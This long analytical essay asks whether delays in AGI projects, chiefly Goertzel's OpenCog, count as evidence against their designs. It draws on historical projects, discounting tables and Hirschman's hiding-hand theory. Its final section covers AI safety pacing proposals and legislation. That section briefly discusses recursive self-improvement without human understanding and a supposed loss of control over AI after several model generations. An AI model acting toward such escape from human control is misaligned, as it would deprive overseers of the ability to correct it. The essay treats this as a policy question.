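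When Thorne's date passed, physicists had little reason to doubt that gravitational waves existed, because astronomers had already found a pair of stars losing energy at the rate the theory predicted. The delay could be evidence against the detectors, but engineers could measure their sensitivity and keep improving it.

Both projects are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often late projects have sound designs, but they show what kind of evidence can reasonably outweigh a delay. Goertzel has something like the astronomers' pair of stars, since human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, but he lacks anything like the measurements of the detectors to show how near his own design is to working.

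### On schedule without the intelligence

Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to its plan but did not achieve its larger aim. After researchers showed one of its computers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, Ewing Lusk of the laboratory told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the project was "pretty much on track". But computer specialists said in the same article that it had veered away from advancing AI. It was now trying to lead in logic programming and parallel processing, in which a computer works along several paths at once.

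Lack of money did not hold back the Fifth Generation project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The investment was nearly 17 times what Goertzel wanted for his artificial toddler.

The project's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, helps explain why the project stayed on schedule. The managers divided the work into three stages and wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one, so that it would reflect what they had achieved. This is a sensible way to run research, but it allows a team to meet every detailed plan while moving away from the original goal.

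Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from parallelism and the demonstration that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Another reviewer judged the project by its research plan "and not the vision" (*FGCS Project Evaluation Report*). The press was less willing to separate the plan from the vision. In a *New York Times* caption that San José State University reprints, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that people had once criticized the project as reckless and now criticized it for failing to achieve "such grand goals".

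Reaching a milestone is evidence for a design only to the extent that a wrong design would be less likely to reach it. Capable engineers could have built fast inference computers on time whether or not logic programming led to intelligence, so their success was hardly a test of that idea. Missed milestones are often just as uninformative. Suppose a design has a 50 percent chance of being right, and a working design would miss some early date 50 percent of the time and a wrong one 60 percent. A miss then lowers the chance that the design is right only to about 45 percent. Missing the date for AGI itself can be stronger evidence, because a wrong design can never reach AGI.

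### Explanations for OpenCog's shortfall

At the beginning of 2019, the year first given for human-level AGI in OpenCog's roadmap, members of an AGI mailing list discussed what had gone wrong. Mahoney (2019) described the project's problems in *The future of AGI*. Two learning programs, MOSES and a vision system called DeStin, had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. The language component, RelEx, was rule-based and brittle, had trouble with ambiguous sentences, and could not learn effectively from ordinary text. The Atomspace scaled poorly across several computers, and the team had never integrated it as planned. There was no knowledge base, and investors and developers lost interest.

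These failures have different causes. The weak hardware was a money problem. Building a language system that can't learn from text was a bad choice of method, and with more money the team would mainly have found that out sooner. The Atomspace's poor scaling could be due to money or method. Money may explain it, because Goertzel never got the funding for the programmers who were to make OpenCog run efficiently on a network of machines. But he wrote in 2010 that OpenCog was already "capable of supporting the project".

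Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, had just published a blog post on the project's status. In Mahoney's summary, Vepstas compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky with binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope. By that comparison, AGI research was held back by a lack of resources. But in a later message in *The future of AGI*, Vepstas was "perplexed" that nobody tried the obvious things, and was quite certain that one could do better than neural networks "and more easily". If so, the field needed better ideas, or people willing to listen to them, more than it needed resources.

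Goertzel replied to Mahoney that OpenCog had attracted less funding and progressed more slowly than he had hoped, but he believed its architecture and ideas remained sound. He pointed out that in the 1960s and early 1970s, deep neural networks had also fallen short of their inventors' hopes for funding and progress. The funding and hardware eventually came, and he said the networks' success now looked inevitable, although it had seemed a long way off when he taught neural networks in the 1990s.

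The comparison shows that a good idea can look unpromising for decades. But neural networks are an exception, since most of the ideas that lacked money in 1970 have not come back. Researchers also had to change the idea before it worked, because the early networks had no good method for training many layers. And neural networks were useful long before they attracted large investments. Banks were using them to read handwritten checks in the 1990s.

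In the same reply, Goertzel predicted that once AI could handle language well enough, it would learn a great deal by reading the web, and nobody would have to type the knowledge in. Language models have since done this, but in a way that is awkward for his design. They learned language and knowledge together from the text, without a separate language component such as RelEx.

The people who knew OpenCog best repaired different parts of it. Goertzel's group rewrote the Atomspace and kept PLN, MOSES and the attention system. A 2024 status page from OpenCog, which gives Vepstas as the contact, lists the old Atomspace as supported and the other three as abandoned. The page also describes having far more ideas than time or money, so a shortage of programmers may explain some of what Vepstas dropped. Still, if insiders can't agree on which half of the system failed, an outsider can't work it out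 from the delay alone.

The rebuilding revealed some problems that money doesn't explain. Two developers had connected OpenCog to Torch, a library for neural networks, and Goertzel and colleagues report that OpenCog was considerably slower than modern neural network software, especially on graphics chips. The team then decided it needed a new programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had once concluded that serious AGI researchers should resist the temptation to create a language, because some of them find 30 years later that they have spent their careers on it. He thought this case was different because years of prototypes had shown the team what the language had to do.

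He may be right about that. But the 2010 budget didn't include a new language or a rewrite of the core software. In his 2026 recruitment post, Goertzel wrote that over the last few years his colleagues had "finally" been building infrastructure that could scale. The design had therefore needed a large piece of work that he hadn't listed when he said he had a recipe. This weakens his claim to know what needed to be done. His theory of how the parts should work together could still be right, just as the principle of the bomb was right despite the committee's mistakes about plutonium.

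Both explanations probably deserve some weight. Lack of money is the main reason nobody has properly tested the whole design, so the missed dates are much weaker evidence against it than the length of the delay makes them seem. But the language component and the software framework failed for reasons that money alone would not have fixed. Cognitive synergy, the central idea, has neither succeeded nor decisively failed. Someone who began with even odds might reasonably end up anywhere between the 11 and 43 percent of the earlier example, and better records of how much work the team has done would narrow that range.

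### The bitter lesson

A month after the mailing-list discussion, a short essay by Richard Sutton questioned whether a correct core design had ever mattered most. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more and more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.

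He gave examples from four fields. In chess, researchers tried to capture how good players think, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat those statistical methods. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

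Sutton concluded from these cases that building in knowledge always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but later holds progress back, and that the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. If he is right, funders should worry less about whether a careful design is correct and more about whether it keeps improving as computers get cheaper. Judging a project by its design, as conclusion (4) recommends, would then lead them to the wrong projects.

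The mailing list has an example of the attitude he had in mind. Peter Voss, who runs an AGI company, wrote that his team had made steady progress for 17 years on only about $10 million. He thought DeepMind had spent $200 million or $300 million poorly because it lacked "a proper theory of intelligence". DeepMind, now part of Google, went on to become one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

It is less clear how far the lesson applies to CogPrime. Goertzel never wanted to type in everything a mind needs to know, and told a 2023 workshop that the idea had struck him as absurd when he was young. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and CogPrime uses both, since MOSES searches for programs and other parts learn patterns. Sutton would object to the design that combines them, because its division into reasoning, attention, goals and several kinds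 of memory reflects how people think they think. He says that building this in doesn't work in the long run.

Goertzel replied that Mahoney, who had also stressed hardware, underrated what fundamental improvements in algorithms could do. Algorithms did improve faster than Cotra expected in 2020, though mostly within the neural network approach. In 2026 Goertzel argued that this approach was reaching its limits, because ten times as much training compute now brought only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. But METR reported in an update that November that some AI abilities were still growing exponentially. The economist Brad DeLong accepts that Sutton's methods keep winning, but asks on what range of problems, and suggests that problems outside that range may teach a different lesson (DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*).

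The bitter lesson is also hard to use for choosing between projects in advance. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* points out that whether a method scales becomes clear only after someone has invested enough to relax the limits on computing. Before then, a general method may look no better than a dead end, as neural networks did to many researchers in the 1990s. OpenCog's supporters can fairly say that MOSES never had the hardware to show what it could do, but that defense doesn't apply to the old Atomspace, which ran into trouble when developers tried to spread it over more machines.

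Somebody still has to design the general method. Sutton wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, but he notes that modern vision networks still have convolution built in, which assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* quotes researchers who agree that flexible methods have always won in the long run, but who add that without the right assumptions "generalization is impossible". Evolutionary search is about as general as a method can be and can use any amount of computing power, yet neural networks were the ones that learned to produce language. Choosing between the two meant choosing a core design, though a much simpler one than CogPrime.

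## Whether delay matters if the design is right

Premise (3) of Goertzel's argument is that work is still about as worthwhile if it takes up to about five times as long as estimated. We can test this by assuming that the design is certain to work and only the completion date is uncertain.

Underestimating how long the work will take doesn't slow it down, but it can lead researchers to take on a longer job than they intended, such as one that takes 15 years when they expected three. Whether they would still have chosen it depends on how much value the result loses by coming later, how much the extra years cost, whether the funding lasts, and whether someone else succeeds first with another method.

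### Later benefits and faster rivals

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of *r*, a benefit *T* years away is worth exp(−*rT*) times its full value. Likewise, if rivals succeed at a steady rate of *h* a year, the chance that none has succeeded after *T* years is exp(−*hT*).

The table uses 3 percent a year for *r* and 5 percent for *h*. It starts from the two ends of Goertzel's 2008 range and multiplies each by 5 and by 10. The last column combines the two losses, assuming that coming second is worth nothing.

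| Years until the result | Value kept at a 3% discount | Chance of still being first | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (short end) | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| 15 (5 times) | 64% | 47% | 30% |
| 30 (10 times) | 41% | 22% | 9% |
| 10 (long end) | 74% | 61% | 45% |
| 50 (5 times) | 22% | 8% | 2% |
| 100 (10 times) | 5% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

A project estimated at three years that takes 15 keeps about 38 percent of the value it would have had on time, and one estimated at ten years that takes 50 keeps about 4 percent. If "about as worthwhile" means keeping at least 80 percent, the two rates can add up to at most about 1.9 percent a year for the first project and 0.6 percent for the second. So (3) holds only for someone who values later benefits almost as much as earlier ones and has few rivals.

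Delay matters even at a discount rate of zero, which values a cure in 2050 as much as the same cure in 2030, because people who die in the meantime never receive it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent one death in 20, a further 12 years without it would mean about 36 million preventable deaths. Preventing them may be a small share of all the good AGI could do over the centuries, but it is still a reason to care about the date.

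The table probably overstates how much is lost when a rival builds AGI first. If the rival's system is as safe and as widely available, the world gets the benefits sooner. The slower team's design could also turn out to be cheaper or more reliable. If coming second is worth half as much as coming first, the risk from rivals lowers the project's expected value from 93 percent if it takes the planned three years to 74 percent if it takes 15, instead of from 86 to 47.

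Goertzel also had fewer rivals in 2008. He had guessed that reaching AGI through the human brain would take until around 2040. If he gave that route an even chance of succeeding by then, its chance of succeeding in any given year was only about 2 percent, and a 15-year project would have had a 72 percent chance of finishing first.

The risk is greater now. Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation implies about a 5 percent chance each year from late 2026. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, which implies nearly 20 percent a year if he means an even chance by then. At Patel's rate, a three-year project has a 55 percent chance of finishing first and a 15-year project has a 5 percent chance. Premise (3) was therefore much easier to defend when Goertzel wrote it than it would be for someone starting an AGI project today.

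### Paying for the extra years

At the $5 million a year of Goertzel's 2010 budget, five years of work would cost $25 million and 25 years would cost $125 million. Discounted at 3 percent a year, those costs are about $23 million and $88 million. The same discounting would leave the result with 86 percent of its value after five years and 47 percent after 25, so taking 25 years would cut the benefit per dollar to about a seventh of what it would be after five.

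A supporter could answer that AGI would be worth trillions of dollars, so even a seventh of the original return would justify the expense. That is a good argument that the late project is worthwhile, but not that it is *about as* worthwhile as it would have been on time. It also doesn't help a funder choose between two AGI projects, since both teams can make it.

A project that is late because it lacks funding avoids most of this expense, but it may shut down before it finishes. Suppose a team depends on three-year grants, and each time one ends there is an 80 percent chance of another. The team can finish a three-year job on its first grant. A 15-year job needs four renewals, and the chance of getting them all is 41 percent. A 30-year job needs nine, and the chance falls to 13 percent.

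The real chances are probably worse, because a funder may take a missed date as evidence against the design and stop paying. So a team with a working design could fail because it promised results too soon. A funder might still be patient in the sixth year if told to expect 15, but probably not if told to expect three.

Work can continue after the money runs out, since Goertzel's ideas survived the end of Webmind. But newcomers need time to learn the system, so a team that breaks up and re-forms will have to do some of the work twice.

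### Ten times the estimate as a stopping rule

Goertzel said that an error of a factor of 10 would make him seriously consider other work. Whether that is a good stopping rule depends on what else he could do. In the table, a three-year project that takes 30 years is worth about a ninth of what it would be worth on time, so the rule suits researchers whose next-best project is worth about a ninth as much as AGI delivered on schedule. If their next-best project is worth half as much, they should switch once they expect the work to take more than about 12 years, a factor of 4. For a ten-year estimate, waiting for a factor of 10 makes sense only if their next-best project is worth less than a thousandth as much as AGI delivered on schedule.

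This reasoning assumes that the researchers know the true duration at the start. In practice they learn it gradually, after some of those years have already passed. Suppose they have worked for 29 years and now believe they need three more. If they are right, finishing is as attractive as it seemed on the first day, and it would be foolish to stop because the estimated total now exceeds 30 years.

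But people who always expect to need three more years will always have this reason to continue. Goertzel thought he had about as much funded work left in 2020 as in 2007, so by this reasoning the project looked about equally worth continuing both times. A better rule would use the old estimates to correct the new one. If a team's earlier three-year estimates have run over by a factor of 5, it should treat "three more years" as 15 and compare that with its alternatives.

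Teams can also avoid a stopping rule by measuring delay from a new estimate. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) describes how the organizers of the 2012 London Olympics revised the budget and then measured their spending against the new figure, which made a large overrun look like a small saving. The builders of the Øresund bridge between Denmark and Sweden made an overrun disappear in the same way. An AGI team may do this without meaning to mislead anyone. When it rewrites its software under a new name, it makes a new estimate, and someone has to decide whether the years spent on the old version still count.

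The people who apply the rule usually have the most to lose from it, because much of what a researcher learns in 18 years with one design would be useless on another. A rule is easier to keep if someone else controls the money and has agreed on the review dates in advance, as American fusion planners proposed in 1976.

### A student who didn't know the odds

Researchers who worked all this out beforehand might never begin. Goertzel has used a story about the mathematician George Dantzig to defend ignoring the odds. In 1939, Dantzig was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He arrived late for Jerzy Neyman's statistics class and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. A few days later he handed in his answers and apologized for taking so long, because the problems had seemed a little harder than usual. Weeks later, Neyman told him that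 they were famous unsolved problems.

If Dantzig had known the problems were unsolved, he might not have tried them. Their reputation would have misled him, because a talented student who treated them as ordinary exercises could solve them. AGI had a similar reputation in 2008, when many experts thought it was centuries away and some refused to discuss it. Those experts now look far too pessimistic, and a young researcher who listened to them might have missed the most important period in the field's history.

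But Dantzig risked only a few days, and his story is famous only because he succeeded. Suppose a student who tries a famous problem without knowing its reputation has a one-in-a-hundred chance of solving it. If each attempt takes a week, a solution will take about two years of students' time on average, which is well worth it. If each attempt takes five years, a solution will take 500. Ignoring the odds is a good policy when attempts are short, but an AGI project is one of the most time-consuming things a computer scientist can attempt.

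### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman turned the same intuition into a theory. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) opens with the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. Its planners had counted on the region's bamboo forests for raw material. Some years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, which happens only once in several decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began experimenting with other plants. If the planners had foreseen the problem, they might never have built the mill.

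Hirschman argued that people underestimate how difficult a project will be, but also how inventive they will become once they are stuck with it. The two errors cancel, so the project turns out about as well as they had hoped, or better. In his metaphor, a hiding hand conceals the difficulties until it is too late to turn back. If he was right, a schedule estimate that is too short by a factor of five could do more good than an accurate one.

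*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) describes two illusions that Hirschman thought get such projects started. Planners may present a new project as a simple copy of something that has worked elsewhere, or they may believe that experts have already found all the answers and the plan only needs to be followed. This second belief is close to Goertzel's confidence in a well-defined plan. Hirschman thought it was false, and that projects succeeded because people improvised when the plan failed. His theory is therefore a good defense of starting an AGI project with an optimistic date, but it gives little support to the claim that its builders know what needs to be done.

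Hirschman also did not want planners to stay optimistic forever. He called the illusions crutches that let cautious people take their first risks, and thought that the sooner they learned to do without them, the better. By this reasoning, an unrealistic schedule would be easier to excuse for Webmind than for Hyperon, which came after two decades of experience.

Hirschman based his theory on 11 projects. Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, tested it on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. If the theory described the typical project, benefits would have exceeded forecasts by more than costs did. Instead, the average project cost 39 percent more than planned and delivered 10 percent less benefit. Railways cost 40 percent more and carried 34 percent fewer passengers.

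Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both cost and benefit figures for 327 of the projects. Hirschman's pattern appeared in 22 percent of them. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 percent more than planned but attracted 90 percent more traffic. The other 78 percent showed what Flyvbjerg and Sunstein called a malevolent hiding hand, which conceals disappointing benefits as well as high costs. They also found no sign that planners had learned from experience. Cost overruns stayed about the same over the decades, and benefit shortfalls grew slightly worse.

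The researchers measured cost by construction spending and benefit by how much people used the project in its first year. They defend using only the first year by pointing out that projects with few users then also tend to have few later. First-year use is a better measure for a bridge than for research, which may produce nothing useful until near the end.

The test also shows only whether the good and bad surprises canceled out. A project can do worse than planned and still be worth building. In the group of 327 projects, costs averaged 1.53 times the forecast and benefits averaged 0.89 times. A project with those results would still pay for itself if its planners had expected benefits of at least about 1.7 times the cost. So Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's evidence is weaker against the claim that such projects are worth doing than against the claim that they turn out about as worthwhile as planned.

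Three critics replied in the journal *World Development*, and Flyvbjerg answered them there in 2018. Philipp Lepenies denied that Hirschman had meant to offer a testable theory. Graham Room and Lavagnon Ika argued that a fair test would include a project's wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg cited a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, which found that such effects typically add 10 to 20 percent to the benefits when they exist. Even an extra 20 percent would raise the average benefit in the group of 327 to only about 1.07 times the forecast, still far below the increase in costs.

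Ika also asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects they knew. He found the malevolent pattern in only 3 percent and Hirschman's pattern in about 12 percent. Flyvbjerg objected that people remember their own projects too favorably, and that Ika had counted four of the seven points on his scale as success. Random answers would have made 57 percent of the ratings favorable. These are serious faults. But Ika's figures don't support Hirschman even if one accepts them, because a pattern found in about 12 percent of projects is hardly typical. Flyvbjerg agrees that the hiding hand is real and operates in about a fifth of projects, and he says it would be important to understand when it works.

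For research, however, the typical project's outcome may not matter, because a research project can repay its cost hundreds of times over, whereas a railway can't carry a hundred times as many passengers as its planners expected. If one AGI project in 50 succeeded and was worth far more than all 50 had cost, the optimism behind them would have been useful, although it misled 49 of the teams. This is a better argument for ignoring the odds than Dantzig's homework or the paper mill, which Ika himself called "a disastrous development failure". But it shows only that the world may benefit from over-optimistic researchers, and whoever pays for the 49 failures still needs to know the odds.

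### Choosing between projects

Builders who are committed to one design can often ignore the completion date, since it doesn't change what they will do tomorrow, but a funder choosing between two proposals has to consider it, even if both designs are sure to work. Suppose one design would be worth 100 when finished and its team expects to need three years, while the other would be worth 60 and its team expects to need five. At the rates in the table, the first seems to be worth 79 today and the second 40, so the funder picks the first. But if the first takes 15 years and the second would have finished on time, the first is worth only 30 today, and the funder has picked the wrong project.

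If both teams had been too optimistic by the same factor of five, the first project would still have been the better choice. The funder's problem is that some teams are more optimistic than others. A funder can correct for this if it knows how far off each team's past estimates were. Otherwise, it can pay in stages. If a $5 million-a-year project is reviewed after two years, a bad choice costs $10 million instead of $25 million.

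### Safeguards and laws

Unlike funders, people who prepare safeguards against dangerous AI worry that AGI will arrive early, before they are ready, and a late arrival gives them more time. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He asked for this delay even though he believes that people will die without the cures AI could bring.

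Amodei (2026) turned this into a proposal for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without people understanding what is happening.

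Ninety days would be negligible in Goertzel's schedule. But METR estimated in early 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by almost half in 60 days and about three-quarters in 90.

Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days, long enough for growth of about 9 percent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. According to The Straits Times, the delay has already helped the company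 find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these delays are far too short and wants Anthropic to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days at each generation would postpone that by only 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would postpone it by 12 to 18 months, which might be enough time to pass a law or test a new safeguard.

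At a 3 percent discount rate, waiting 60 to 90 days reduces the value of AI's benefits by about 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing those benefits to a catastrophe by slightly more than that. The case for waiting is weaker for a company that waits alone, because its rivals may overtake it and release systems built with less care. Amodei has therefore asked for rules that bind every company.

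Lawmakers work much more slowly than this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Some members of Congress have recently moved faster. On 19 November, three of them announced the outline of a bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). About two weeks later they had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how quickly a company's models improve.

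Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the bill the strongest of three before Congress but call time its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, AI would be able to complete tasks 32 times as long at METR's early-2026 rate, or about six times as long at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months.

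Even if the bill became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until July 2028. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds on time, the system will exist four months before those measures apply. If the work takes about 20 percent longer than planned, the measures will apply first. An overrun of that size would be unremarkable for a software project and would hardly affect the value of OpenAI's research, but it would determine whether the law's main protections were in force when the system arrived.

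A government can't wait for an accurate date, but it can decide whether it would rather act too early or too late. Suppose that each year without the necessary rules does nine times as much harm as each year of having them too soon. The plan with the least expected harm is then to have the rules ready by the date before which AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving. In 2011, Shane Legg put that date at 2018, ten years before his median estimate. A government that followed his forecast would have had its rules in place about eight years before anyone announced AGI, and some of them would have been badly out of date. Under the nine-to-one weighting, that would still have done slightly less harm than having the rules one year late.
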